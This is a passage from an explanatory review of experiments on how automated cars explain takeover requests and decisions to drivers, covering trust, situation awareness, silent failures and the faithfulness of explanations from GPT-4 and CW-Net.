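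Adding an explanation to the advance notice may even have cancelled much of the benefit of the extra time. The short advance notice stands out, with less than half the time pressure of any other version, although Wiehr and colleagues emphasise that people felt most hurried with the beep alone. When the notice included an explanation, time pressure was almost as high as when the explanation came after the beep. Eight participants complained that the longer notice took too long or contained too much information.

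The wording was long. One explanation described a red car's three recent lane changes, suggested that its driver was ill or drunk, and then told the participant to take over. The English translation has 35 words and would take about 14 seconds to say at an ordinary pace. Played after the beep, it would fill nearly all of the time available for the takeover. One participant understood the beep but said, "I forgot because the explanation distracted me."

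The experiment measured liking, workload and trust, not speed or quality of driving. It found no significant differences in trust, but the pandemic stopped it at 23 of the 48 planned participants, and each person experienced each version only once.

Advance explanations have two practical drawbacks. First, the car has to identify the problem early. A car in a city travels several hundred metres in thirty seconds, and Wiehr and colleagues point out that no car can predict that far ahead that somebody will run a red light. Second, the driver may be distracted again before acting. In *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* (2026), 45 people responded to driving videos, and specific cues led to better takeovers than generic ones. The advantage shrank when another task came between the cue and the takeover, although this effect faded with practice.

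### How much to show

Colley and colleagues tested whether more detail helps drivers understand the road in time. They showed 225 people online a one-minute video of an automated car approaching roadworks on a motorway. A takeover request appeared 11 seconds before the end. There were nine groups of 25. One group got no request at all, and the others got one of four levels of detail, either on screen with a warning sound or with a voice as well:

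- a warning with a countdown
- the same warning with the reason
- details such as the distance, the speed limit and nearby vehicles
- those details plus highlights drawn over the road scene

People who got a request felt better prepared. On a five-point scale, they rated the car's timing between 3.60 and 4.24, compared with 2.36 in the group without a request. But extra detail made no significant difference to these ratings among the eight kinds of request.

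The participants also answered four factual questions about things such as the speed limit and the colour of the car in front, and got only 1.45 right on average. Those given the reason for the request scored 1.16 without the voice and 1.20 with it, about the same as those who were only warned. The groups with highlights on the road did better, at 1.72 and 1.84, but people who received no request also scored 1.72. Being told the reason may have made people feel informed without helping them notice anything else.

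People seem to have learned little beyond what the display told them. When asked the speed limit, only 2 of the 25 people who saw the warning and reason knew it, compared with 16 of the 25 who saw a more detailed display.

Colley and colleagues conclude that a plain warning is enough. That may be too strong, because the participants had been told to watch the whole video attentively, and someone looking up from a game has much more to catch up on. Nobody in the study had to steer through the roadworks, either. More persuasive is their practical objection that a car able to identify everything relevant about a difficult scene might not need to hand over control.

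Fu, Zou and Tan (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Interpretable Information Types on Driver's Situational Awareness*, reached the opposite conclusion. In a simulator, 20 people took over shortly before a junction after the car lost track of the lane markings. The central screen showed either a takeover request without explanation, the reason for the failure, its outcome, or both the reason and the outcome. Drivers succeeded 20 percent of the time with no explanation, 35 percent with the reason, 70 percent with the outcome and 90 percent with both. They also rated their situation awareness higher with any explanation than with none.

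These are striking differences, but success meant only that the driver turned the way the navigation display indicated. With three possible directions, guessing would succeed a third of the time, and drivers given no explanation or only the reason did about that well. The messages may have helped drivers read the route from the screen, which is useful, but this doesn't show that drivers controlled the car better. The measure also counts a driver who misses a turning while avoiding a collision as a failure, even though avoiding the collision is more important.

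### When the car's reasons are unreliable

Drivers may also hesitate because they doubt what the car tells them. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, had 30 people ride in a simulated level 3 car with a small talking robot. Everything the robot said was true for half of them, while one in three pieces of information was false for the other half. On the first drive, the robot said what was happening and why, all at once. On the second, it said only what was happening, and drivers could ask for more.

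Drivers with the unreliable robot took 2.45 seconds to take over, compared with 1.54 seconds for those with the reliable one (p = 0.037). Taylor and colleagues suggest that the first group needed extra time to check the road for themselves. Checking is sensible when the robot is often wrong, but the delay could be dangerous in an emergency. Takeover time did not differ significantly when the robot gave the reason automatically (p = 0.91). However, the researchers started timing only after the robot had finished saying "please take over", so the takeover times don't include listening to the request.

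Effects on driving quality were mixed. Drivers with the unreliable robot reached a top speed of about 90 km/h after a takeover on the drive with full explanations, and 85 km/h on the other drive. The researchers think the explanations made people overconfident. Neither reliability nor the amount of explanation significantly affected steering.

The researchers read more into the compliance results than the data can support. Drivers complied less often with the unreliable robot than with the reliable one, but only on the drive where they had to ask for reasons (p = 0.035). Taylor and colleagues infer that full explanations stopped drivers from noticing that the robot was unreliable, which would be a serious drawback. But drivers ignored only nine of the experiment's 240 requests. The test statistics imply that on the drive with full explanations, three people with the unreliable robot and two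 with the reliable one each ignored a request. On the other drive, four people with the unreliable robot did so, and none with the reliable one. An exact test comparing four out of 15 with none out of 15 gives a p-value of about 0.10, so the difference could well be due to chance.

The order of the drives also makes the result less certain, because everyone had the full explanations first. Drivers with the unreliable robot may have complied less on the second drive because they had already heard it make mistakes. Participants also knew that they didn't have to comply, and the car avoided the obstacle by itself if they ignored a request, whereas ignoring one in a real level 3 car could be fatal.

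Takeover times differed significantly between the two robots, but trust ratings did not. Eighteen people preferred to hear everything at once and 12 preferred to ask. Some who liked asking enjoyed the sense of control, while others thought it dangerous to have to request information during a takeover.

### Explaining after the takeover

A car can avoid distracting the driver by explaining a takeover request after the takeover. In 2018, Körber's team tested this with 40 people, half of whom heard an explanation after each of three takeovers. The reasons for the takeovers ranged from obvious to obscure. According to Matsuo and colleagues, the explanation came 14 seconds after the request, too late to affect how quickly the driver took over.

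The explanations had no overall effect on trust or acceptance, much like the late explanations in Du's experiment. In the group with explanations, trust fell after a takeover caused by roadworks. Perhaps those drivers had expected the car to manage roadworks and learned that it couldn't, in which case the fall was reasonable. With 20 people per group, though, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects.

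People who heard the explanations felt more strongly that they understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers. But as Matsuo and colleagues point out, Körber's team did not check whether that understanding was correct. A driver who is wrongly sure of the car's limits may be worse off than one who knows that the limits are unclear.

Matsuo and colleagues therefore tested drivers' understanding directly. Their simulated car could not handle bends of less than 230 metres in radius or fog that cut visibility below 40 metres. Bends and fog often occurred together, so drivers couldn't easily tell which had caused a takeover request. Forty-five people with an average age of 23 read a manual describing these limits and others that never came up, then drove in one of three groups. The first group heard only "Take over!" The second also heard the cause, such as "Thick fog, take over!" The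 third heard the cause and, after switching the automation back on, a ten-second explanation of the limit.

Afterwards, participants judged whether the car could drive itself in 13 combinations of bend and fog. The median score was 9 for the group that heard only the request, 12 for the group that also heard the cause and 13 for the group that heard the full explanation. Each group's score differed significantly from the other two. Workload did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.43).

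This arrangement avoids much of the conflict between speed and understanding. The request takes four seconds instead of two, and the longer explanation comes when the car is driving again, on average more than half a minute after the takeover. The test favoured the third group somewhat, because the explanations repeated the exact figures needed for the answers. Participants also had no other task, so they could give the explanations more attention than someone returning to a film. Still, drivers need to know the car's limits to anticipate a takeover, and the group that had heard the explanations also crashed least often when the car failed to request one.

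## Do explanations help drivers notice failures that the car does not announce?

Explanations may help drivers notice failures that the car does not announce, but the evidence comes mainly from two small simulator experiments. In one, displays of what the car had detected or planned did not significantly change how often drivers took over, although some of the displays made drivers feel more aware of the situation. In the other, drivers who had repeatedly heard why the car handed over control were much more likely to intervene when it failed to request a takeover.

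Silent failures are the strictest test of supervision because no takeover request alerts the driver that something is wrong. The driver has to spot the problem while the car is still driving smoothly, conclude that the car won't deal with it, and intervene in time. In the simulator experiment in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), for example, the car overtakes across the path of a motorcyclist it hasn't detected and hits the motorcyclist unless the driver steps in.

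Drivers are also slower to respond to hazards when they are only supervising. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared drivers' responses to the same hazards in both kinds of driving, by day and after dark. In Level 2 driving, they began braking or steering significantly later and came closer to a collision. When driving manually, most acted before the hazard had fully developed.

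### Explanations built on a wrong perception

Most research on explanations assumes that the car has perceived the road correctly. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, its explanation can't mention the pedestrian, so the explanation and the driving will be based on the same error.

The effect on the driver depends on the form of the explanation. If the car speaks only when it detects something, silence could mean that the road is clear or that the car has missed a hazard. Silence would be even less informative with the selective car in Hamid's experiment, which, by design, did not mention a pedestrian it had detected. If the car missed a hazard, a message such as "Road clear, continuing" would be worse than silence, because it would reassure the driver when they needed to brake.

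A continuous display avoids some of these problems. If the car marks every object it has detected, an unmarked pedestrian is a sign that the car has missed them. This works only if the driver notices the missing mark and realises what it means.

### Showing what the car detects and plans

In *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), Wang, Yan and colleagues tested two such displays, separately and together. The 48 participants, aged 23 to 42, owned or were familiar with cars with driver assistance. They supervised a level 2 car in a moving simulator, half of them by day and half at night. Twelve had no display, and three other groups of 12 saw graphics projected over the view of the road.

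In one failure in the experiment, a pedestrian walked out from behind a parked vehicle. The table shows what each group would see if the car detected the pedestrian and if it did not.

| Display | Pedestrian detected | Pedestrian missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No graphics | No graphics |
| Detected objects | A labelled blue box around the pedestrian | Boxes around other objects, but none around the pedestrian |
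| Planned path | A green line that avoids the pedestrian | A green line that runs through the pedestrian |
| Both | The box and the avoiding line | No box, and a line through the pedestrian |

The parked vehicle comes into view about 70 metres ahead. The display looks normal at that point, because no sensor could be expected to see the pedestrian behind the vehicle. When the pedestrian steps out, a driver with the object display has to notice that the pedestrian has no box. A driver with the planned path has a more direct clue, because the line shows the car continuing for the next three to five seconds. A driver with both displays can see that the car hasn't detected the pedestrian and isn't going to stop.

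Neither display is an alarm, so a driver looking elsewhere may miss both the pedestrian and the clue. The displays are more likely to help a driver who has seen the pedestrian but is waiting to find out whether the car will brake.

Each driver was supposed to face six silent failures. In three, a hazard such as roadworks or a pedestrian crossing against a red light was visible from the start. In the other three, the hazard was hidden at first, and drivers had to infer it from a clue such as a parked vehicle or an advertising board at the roadside. The hazard or clue was visible for 8 to 15 seconds.

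### How often drivers took over

Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 failures that Wang and colleagues summarise, and missed the other 32. The type of display had no significant effect on whether they took over (p = 0.2). The 48 drivers should each have faced six failures, or 288 in total, and the paper doesn't account for the other 70.

The visibility of the hazard and the lighting made much more difference than explanations did. The odds of a takeover were about nine times higher for visible hazards than for hidden ones, and about 15 times higher by day than at night. For example, if drivers caught 68 percent of failures at night, odds 15 times higher would mean they caught 97 percent by day. Drivers also acted about a second earlier when the hazard was visible, and about 0.6 seconds earlier by day.

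It is quite possible that the experiment missed an effect of the displays. The team calculated that it had only a 43 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of display type. The result therefore doesn't show that the displays were useless, but it gives carmakers no good basis for claiming that they prevent crashes.

The takeover rate of 85 percent probably overstates the drivers' ability to take over. They had practised on a silent failure beforehand and then met another every few minutes, so they had good reason to expect more. A takeover also counted as successful as soon as the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by more than 10 percent. The simulator then paused and skipped the rest of the event, so nobody had to complete the manoeuvre.

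Some of those takeovers might have come too late. On average, drivers took over 1.1 seconds before the car would have hit the pedestrian. If that average counts missed failures as zero, the drivers who did take over acted about 1.3 seconds before impact. At 50 km/h, a car travels 15 to 18 metres in that time and needs about 13 metres to stop under hard braking. An average driver might just have stopped in time, but one who acted half a second later would have hit the pedestrian.

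Wang and colleagues also classed any takeover outside the failures as an error, but they don't report how many there were. Without that number, we can't tell whether a display helped drivers distinguish failures from normal driving or only changed how readily they took over.

### Awareness from one display, trust from another

After each event, drivers rated their situation awareness and their trust in the car. Those who saw the detected objects rated their awareness 0.61 points (about two thirds of a standard deviation) higher than drivers with no display, and 0.45 points higher than drivers who saw both displays. Wang and colleagues suggest that the combined display may have been too cluttered.

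However, displaying the planned path raised trust by 15.5 points compared with no display, and the combined display raised it by 20.8 points. The object display did not raise trust significantly. Participants' trust ratings ranged from 0 to 91.

The object display looks more promising for supervision because it shows what the car has detected, which is what the driver needs to check. A driver who sees boxes around two cars but none around a cyclist can tell that the car has missed the cyclist. The planned path seems better at making people comfortable. Drivers who can see that the planned path goes straight won't be surprised when the car follows it, even if going straight is a mistake.

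The increase in trust is a little worrying because every rating in this experiment followed a failure. Drivers trusted a car that had just shown them a path through a hazard more than one that had shown them nothing. All the cars failed in the same situations, so drivers had no reason based on performance to trust one more than another. A more favourable interpretation is that drivers may reasonably prefer a car whose mistakes they can see coming.

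Wang and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from a 2023 experiment by Jung's team, in which projecting the car's planned path onto the windscreen improved drivers' responses to silent failures. They describe the hazards in such earlier studies as relatively simple. A path display might help more when the car drifts slowly out of its lane than when a pedestrian suddenly appears. The projected line would leave the lane before the car did, but it would conflict with the pedestrian only at the last moment.

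The paper's results also show that drivers rated both their awareness and their trust lower at night. Its discussion contradicts this by describing a "night-time vigilance effect" in which awareness was higher. The results are more credible, and they fit the finding that drivers missed more failures at night.

### Did awareness lead to takeovers?

Wang and colleagues argue that the displays improved takeovers indirectly, by making drivers more aware. They base this on a mediation analysis, which divides a display's effect into a part that passes through awareness and a part that doesn't. For the object display, the effect of the display on awareness was 0.84, and the effect of awareness on takeover was 0.51. Their product, 0.43, is the indirect effect (95 percent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.69).

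Adding the two parts gives a rough estimate of what each display did overall.

| Display | Effect through awareness | Remaining effect | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detected objects | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Planned path | 0.33 | −0.34 | −0.02 |
| Both | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

On the scale such models normally use, an effect of 0.44 would raise a takeover rate from 80 percent to about 90 percent. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but the estimate is very uncertain. The interval for the remaining effect of the object display alone runs from −0.68 to 0.70. For the planned path, the apparent benefit through awareness disappears once the remaining effect is included.

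The first link is fairly convincing for the object display. The researchers decided who saw it, so it probably caused the higher awareness ratings. The second link is much weaker because nobody assigned drivers to be more or less aware. Naturally attentive drivers may both rate their awareness highly and take over more often, whatever is on the windscreen.

The timing of the questionnaire is a further problem, because drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew whether they had acted. The boxes may have made people feel better informed simply because everything had a label, and people who had just taken over may have felt more aware than people who had just missed a hazard. If so, the analysis would find an indirect effect even if the boxes never changed a takeover. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

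A study would avoid this problem if it paused the drive before the collision to give the standard test of situation awareness. If drivers with boxes scored higher and then took over more often, the evidence that awareness explains the extra takeovers would be much stronger.

The experiment also depended on a display that showed the car's mistakes perfectly. The researchers drove the route themselves, recorded it, and then removed the boxes or redrew the path to simulate a failure. In a real car, one program might draw the boxes while another chose the path, so the car could fail to stop for a pedestrian even though the display showed a box around them. A display can reveal a failure only if it reflects what the driving software is acting on. CW-Net, a system described in the next section, aims to do this.

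### Teaching drivers what the car can't do

A driver who knows that the car can't handle sharp bends can take over before reaching one, without help from a display. The difficulty is getting drivers to learn and remember such limits.

Matsuo and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Boelhouwer's team in which information from a user manual did not help drivers decide correctly when to take over. In another study that year, by Ebnali's team, video or simulator training helped drivers take over faster and more accurately, and the simulator training was better at teaching them whether a takeover was necessary. Zhou's team found in 2021 that explaining a level 3 car's limits beforehand helped drivers respond to their first takeover request. According to Matsuo and colleagues, however, such benefits fade because after a few requests drivers forget what they have learned.

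The researchers' solution was to keep teaching drivers during the drive. In the experiment described in the previous section, one group heard only "Take over!", a second also heard the cause, and a third heard the cause and later an explanation of the car's limit. All 45 participants went through 13 situations involving bends and fog. The car issued a takeover request in eight of them and handled the other five without help.

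In the fourteenth situation, the car approached a sharp bend in clear weather and did not issue a takeover request. The automation switched itself off when it reached its limit, and the only sign was a changed icon on the head-up display. A driver who still did nothing hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later.

| What drivers had heard earlier | Took over before the automation switched off | Crashed |
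| --- | --- | --- |
| Request only | 4 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Request and cause | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Request and cause, then explanation | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

These results are the best evidence so far that explanations can prepare drivers for a failure the car doesn't announce. The number of crashes differed significantly among the three groups (p = 0.044). Drivers who had heard the full explanations also took over significantly earlier than those who had heard only the request (p = 0.005).

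The benefit seems to have come from the later explanation. Naming the cause improved drivers' comprehension test scores but hardly changed what they did when the request failed to come. But the difference between the second and third groups is less certain than it looks in the table. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for early takeovers and 0.08 for crashes, before correcting for multiple comparisons.

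One possible explanation is that the third group had learned a rule they could apply. They had heard the exact limit for bends four times, and road signs in the simulator showed how sharp each bend was. They had also encountered an almost identical bend four situations earlier, where the car did ask them to take over. Few limits of a real car are this easy to state as a number and check against a sign.

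The explanations might also have made people more inclined to take over at any bend. Matsuo and colleagues don't report how many unneeded takeovers there were in the five situations that the car could handle, which would have helped to check this. The comprehension test gives some evidence against it. Someone who answered that the car could never cope would have scored 8 out of 13, but most of the third group got full marks, so they knew when to leave the car alone as well as when to take over.

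The drivers' freedom to watch the road also matters, because knowing about sharp bends is little help to someone who misses one while watching a film. The researchers tested everyone within a single session, so the experiment can't show whether drivers would still remember the lesson a week later.

A more basic limitation of teaching is that drivers can anticipate only predictable failures. *Driver Gaze Behaviour* (DeGuzman, 2019) compared these with unpredictable failures, such as mechanical faults and software errors. All 16 drivers had been trained to recognise the predictable kind. They changed how they monitored the road before predictable failures, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than they did for unpredictable ones. Because everyone had the same training, the comparison doesn't measure how much the training helped.

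Drivers can predict that the car may fail at a sharp bend, but they usually can't predict that it will miss a particular pedestrian on a clear day. A driver could learn that the car sometimes misses pedestrians, but would still have to judge each case on the spot. A display of detected objects could help by showing whether the car has detected the pedestrian, which teaching can't do.

### Drivers who watched and did not act

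Drivers may fail to intervene even when they know the car's limits and are looking at the hazard. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 Volvo employees on a test track, in a real car that followed another vehicle almost perfectly for half an hour. The vehicle in front then swerved to reveal either a stationary inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag about three seconds ahead.

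In the first of three experiments, 30 drivers received brief instructions to supervise the car, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. More than a third of these drivers looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

In the other two experiments, the car did not brake, and the researchers tried to keep drivers engaged. Sixteen drivers read a manual that described the car's limits and their own responsibility. Sixty others had classroom training, which included a video of the car failing to detect an obstacle in the road. All 76 received reminders when they looked away for too long, and half of the classroom group also received reminders to hold the wheel.

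The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the obstacle. Classroom training made little difference. Sixteen of the 60 trained drivers crashed, compared with five of the 16 who had only read the manual. Among the trained drivers, nine of the 30 who got hands-on-wheel reminders crashed, as did seven of the 30 who did not.

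Many of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to handle the situation, or had realised too late that it wouldn't. Those who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.24 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.84 for those who avoided the obstacle. This difference fits the drivers' explanations, although they gave the ratings afterwards, as with the awareness ratings in Wang's experiment, so some may have reported high trust to make sense of having done nothing.

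Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers need to see the hazard and also understand that they must act. The artificial setting may have exaggerated the problem, because participants knew they were in a test, two members of the research team were in the car, and some participants thought hitting the obstacle would be harmless. But the setting can't account for all the drivers who said they had trusted the car.

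These results differ from Matsuo's, even though both teams taught drivers about the car's limits. Matsuo's drivers had just been through eight takeover requests, with frequent reminders that the car needed their help. Most of Victor's trained drivers had attended a class between a day and two weeks earlier, and had then watched the car drive without a mistake for 30 minutes. That half hour may have influenced them more than the class did. The failures also differed in how much warning drivers had, since a driver can see a bend coming for longer than an obstacle hidden behind another vehicle.

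A display might have helped Victor's drivers, who seem to have held back because they were unsure whether the car would avoid the rubbish bag. A planned path running straight through the bag would have shown that it wouldn't. But they would have had only three seconds to notice the line, believe it and steer. Wang's experiment can't show whether drivers would do this after a long period without problems, because its failures came so close together.

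### When a less cautious car keeps drivers alert

If good driving makes people complacent, a car that makes more mistakes may keep them alert. *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) tested this with 48 people in a simulated suburb. The cars' automatic emergency braking either sometimes missed hazards, worked perfectly, or sometimes braked for no reason. The study classed the cars as level 3 but required drivers to monitor them, a duty that the current standard assigns to level 2.

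Drivers were more vigilant and responded better to a potentially fatal failure when the braking system was less sensitive. They performed significantly worse with higher levels of automation, whichever kind of error the system tended to make. Drivers of an overcautious car may assume that it will brake for every hazard, and so be less prepared when it misses one.

This doesn't mean that carmakers should make their systems less sensitive, because drivers' greater vigilance might not make up for the extra failures. Suppose a sensitive car misses two hazards in a given distance, and its driver catches 72 percent of them, as Victor's drivers did. On average, 0.56 hazards lead to a crash. If a less sensitive car misses ten hazards over the same distance, its driver would have to catch more than 94 percent of them to crash less often.

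Explanations might be a safer way to remind drivers that the car is fallible. A display that briefly labels a van as a bus reveals a weakness in the car's perception without endangering anyone. In the Oxford experiment, frequent errors like this made passengers anxious, which is a drawback in a car that needs no supervision. Some of that unease might benefit level 2 drivers if it makes them watch the road more closely and doesn't make them brake needlessly. None of these experiments tested whether showing drivers harmless errors helps them catch dangerous ones.

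## Can an explanation show what the driving software is acting on?

An explanation can show what the driving software is acting on if the software uses the information in the explanation to choose its path. Few in-vehicle explanations work this way. The main exception is CW-Net, which researchers at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional tested in a real car. In one test, its display made the safety driver more cautious, with good reason. But the tests didn't measure whether such displays help drivers take over in time.

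### Explanations added afterwards

A faithful explanation states what caused the car's decision. An after-the-fact explanation is a plausible account produced separately from the decision. It may be true, but the car would drive the same way if it were false. The term refers to where the explanation comes from, not when the passenger hears it, so an explanation spoken seven seconds before the car stops can still be after-the-fact.

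Most simulator experiments use scripted messages, which are after-the-fact explanations in this sense. "Thick fog, take over!" was correct in Matsuo's experiment because the same researchers set the fog limit and wrote the message. The decision tree in the Oxford experiment was also separate from the driving software. That separation hardly matters in a study of how passengers react. But a carmaker can't script a message for every street, so it needs software that composes explanations as the car drives.

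A language model can explain what the driving software is acting on. In *What's Happening*, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2025) added GPT-4 to a simulated self-driving car. Their "multimodal interpreter" combines GPT-4's spoken explanations with a screen showing a map, text and a view of the car from above. GPT-4 receives information about the surroundings and the car's speed, braking and changes of direction. It stays silent while the car drives steadily, describes ordinary manoeuvres ("Turn right ahead") and adds a reason for sudden ones ("Pedestrian ahead, stop and wait"). Passengers can also ask it questions, such as where they are.

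This information covers what the car did and what was nearby, but not why the planner, the software that chooses the car's path, made its choice. If a software fault made the car brake near a pedestrian, the explanation would probably still be "Pedestrian ahead", and the passenger would hear a plausible but wrong reason for the stop.

Luo and colleagues tested the interpreter on 20 volunteers, who watched simulated drives in clear weather, in rain and snow, and with a pedestrian suddenly appearing. They first rode without explanations and then, at least a day later, with them. The share who did not trust automated driving fell from 47.4 to 14.2 percent, a drop that the researchers describe as direct proof that the system works.

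The study provides only weak evidence that the interpreter increased trust. No comparison group took the second ride without it, so some of the extra trust may have come from familiarity. The paper also reports 19 valid participants, but the percentages for the second ride fit 14 people. If so, the number of distrustful people fell from nine out of 19 to two out of 14. If all five missing people remained distrustful, 37 percent of the original group would have distrusted the car after the second ride. The team also didn't compare GPT-4's explanations with the planner's actual reasons, so the study can't show whether people came to trust the car because they understood it better.

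### Reasons that come before the plan

Some newer driving models are vision-language models, which work with both images and text, and they write out their reasoning before producing a path. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) found in *More Than Meets the Eye?* that this reasoning may have almost no influence on the path, even though it comes first and so appears to lead to it.

The team trained several versions of such models on about 50,000 examples from nuPlan, a collection of real driving data published by Motional. Some versions wrote out their reasoning before giving a plan, and others gave only the plan. Besides camera images, most versions received text giving the car's current speed, recent movements and navigation goal. The table shows their driving scores over three seconds, in a simulation where each plan affected where the car went next.

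| Version | Driving score |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning, then plan | 92.38 |
| Plan only | 92.60 |
| Plan only, without camera images | 92.54 |
| Reasoning with a contradictory decision swapped in, then plan | 92.17 |
| Reasoning, then plan, without speed, movements or navigation | 79.19 |

Replacing the decision in the written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene lowered the score by only 0.21 points. In a separate test, when the researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent movements, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, the planned manoeuvre changed direction too. The researchers also read one model's outputs by hand. In every case, it had written a correct argument for going one way and then planned to go the other.

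A car that continues its current motion will usually be in the right place three seconds later. Reasoning might matter more in rare situations where continuing would be a mistake. The models also had little chance to learn what real reasons look like, because their training examples contained explanations that GPT-4.1 wrote after seeing the path a human driver took.

More recent work suggests that the problem persists. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) reports a human evaluation that found no clear link between how well a leading driving model drove and how good its reasoning was. The researchers then trained a second model to spot contradictions between what the car observes, the reasoning it writes and what it does. Rewarding the driving model for avoiding these contradictions made its reasoning more consistent. Consistency makes an explanation more useful, but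 it doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the action. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, calls for tests of whether reasoning affects how the car drives.

### How CW-Net works

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, a 2024 preprint by Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, first described CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network). *Nature* published a later version of the paper in September 2026. CW-Net changes how the planner makes a decision instead of using a separate program to describe it.

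The original planner works in three steps:

1. A trajectory generator proposes candidate trajectories, which are paths the car could take.
2. An encoder, E, turns each trajectory, τ, and the planner's information about the scene, h, into a set of numbers.
3. A reward layer, R, turns those numbers into a score, r = R(E(h, τ)), and the car follows the trajectory with the highest score.

The numbers from the encoder mean nothing to a person. CW-Net therefore removes the reward layer and puts a concept classifier, C, in its place. The classifier estimates how strongly each of a fixed list of concepts applies, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". A new reward layer, R′, then scores the trajectory from those estimates alone:

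r′ = R′(C(E(h, τ)))

The driver sees the concepts on a display while the car is driving. The new reward layer receives only the estimates of these concepts, so two trajectories with identical estimates must get identical scores. If a parked van doesn't change any of the estimates, it can't affect which trajectory scores highest.

Kenny and colleagues also used a parallel version, which keeps the original reward layer and runs the concept classifier beside it. The driver sees C(E(h, τ)), but the car acts on R(E(h, τ)). These concepts come from the planner's internal numbers, which makes them better evidence than GPT-4's guess, made without access to those numbers. But changing every concept on the display would not change how the car drives, so the parallel version's explanations are after the fact.

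According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the team trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled driving scenes and to imitate the original planner's decisions. In the preprint, its driving scores were within 1 percent of those of the planners it was compared with, so any loss in performance seems small. But two planners with similar average scores can still brake at different moments. CW-Net's explanations apply to the modified planner, and an engineer can't assume that they also explain every decision of the original.

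### Three cases from the track

Kenny and colleagues put CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi with a safety driver at the wheel. Tomov, one of the researchers, notes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026), an article for Motional, that they used an earlier experimental planner with "notable gaps", so the failures don't show how often Motional's current cars go wrong.

In the first case, the car stopped near parked cars. This test used the parallel version of CW-Net, so the concepts on the display didn't affect the decision to stop. They may have correctly described why the planner stopped the car, but the design didn't guarantee it.

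In the second case, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. According to Tomov, the planner was "hallucinating" one based on its training data.

The explanation was useful because it reported a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. A language model that could see the scene would probably have given the cone as the reason for the stop, as the driver did. Removing the cone ruled it out as the cause, but didn't by itself prove that the car had stopped because the software detected a nonexistent vehicle. A more direct test would be to set the "approaching stopped vehicle" estimate to zero and check whether the planner still stopped the car. The built-in version of CW-Net allows this test because the estimate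 feeds directly into the score.

In the third case, the car repeatedly approached a cyclist and stopped each time. The safety driver reasonably assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist, but the display showed a low value for "close to cyclist". Later analysis showed that the planner had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist, and that a separate emergency braking system had stopped the car.

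The car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to use information about cyclists, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, a news article on the *Nature* paper. In the formula, the cyclist was missing from h, so a path through the cyclist got the same score as it would have on an empty road.

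After seeing the display, the safety driver became more careful around the cyclist, even though the car had stopped successfully every time. Without an explanation, each successful stop would have given the driver another reason to trust the planner. An after-the-fact message such as "Stopping for cyclist" would have added to that misplaced trust.

The case also shows a problem with classing interventions as needed or unneeded. If the driver had started braking before the emergency system did, an experimenter would have to record the intervention as unneeded, because the car would have stopped anyway. Yet braking would have been sensible, since only the emergency system was protecting the cyclist. A good explanation that prompted the driver to brake would therefore have made the driver's record look worse by adding an unneeded intervention.

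### What "causally faithful" leaves open

Tomov calls CW-Net's explanations "causally faithful" and writes that if the car brakes, it is because a concept triggered it. The cyclist case contradicts this, since the emergency system did the braking. The guarantee of faithfulness covers only the step in which the planner scores trajectories, and other parts of the car can still determine what the car does.

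One of those parts is the trajectory generator. If every trajectory it proposes involves slowing down, the car will slow down whatever the concept estimates are. Kenny and colleagues dropped a fourth case after finding that the generator, rather than the displayed concept, had caused the braking. A driver who saw that concept while the car braked would naturally have connected the two.

The design also doesn't guarantee that the concepts match what is on the road. In the preprint, the concept classifier had an accuracy of 54 percent. It detected 77 percent of the concepts that were present (its recall), but only 23 percent of the concepts it reported were present according to the labels (its precision). The display would therefore often show drivers something, such as a stopped vehicle, that wasn't there.

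A supervisor needs to see some of these errors. The false detection of a vehicle near the cone counts as an error in the classifier's score, but it also revealed a fault in the planner. But frequent errors may change how the planner uses a concept. If "approaching stopped vehicle" often scores high on an empty road, the new reward layer may learn to treat a fairly high value as normal. The driver would then read the words as a warning even though the value had little effect on the car.

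Cyclists were the extreme case, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.00, meaning that the classifier never correctly identified one. Nobody could learn anything about the particular cyclist on the track from the low reading, because the display would have shown much the same for any other. The reading was still a valid warning, because the new reward layer depends on the classifier's estimates. A planner with no working estimate for cyclists can't be relied on to avoid them, whether the fault lies in its inputs or in the classifier. In the parallel version, by contrast, a poor classifier could make a planner appear to ignore cyclists when it was responding to them correctly.

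In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested which concepts drove CW-Net's decisions in two simpler tasks, following another aircraft in a simulation and driving a car round a track in a basic racing game. Julie Shah of MIT is a senior author of both this paper and the one on CW-Net. The team swapped the internal values for different concepts between similar situations and measured how much the output changed. If the explanations were faithful, the concepts that were present should have accounted for nearly all of the change.

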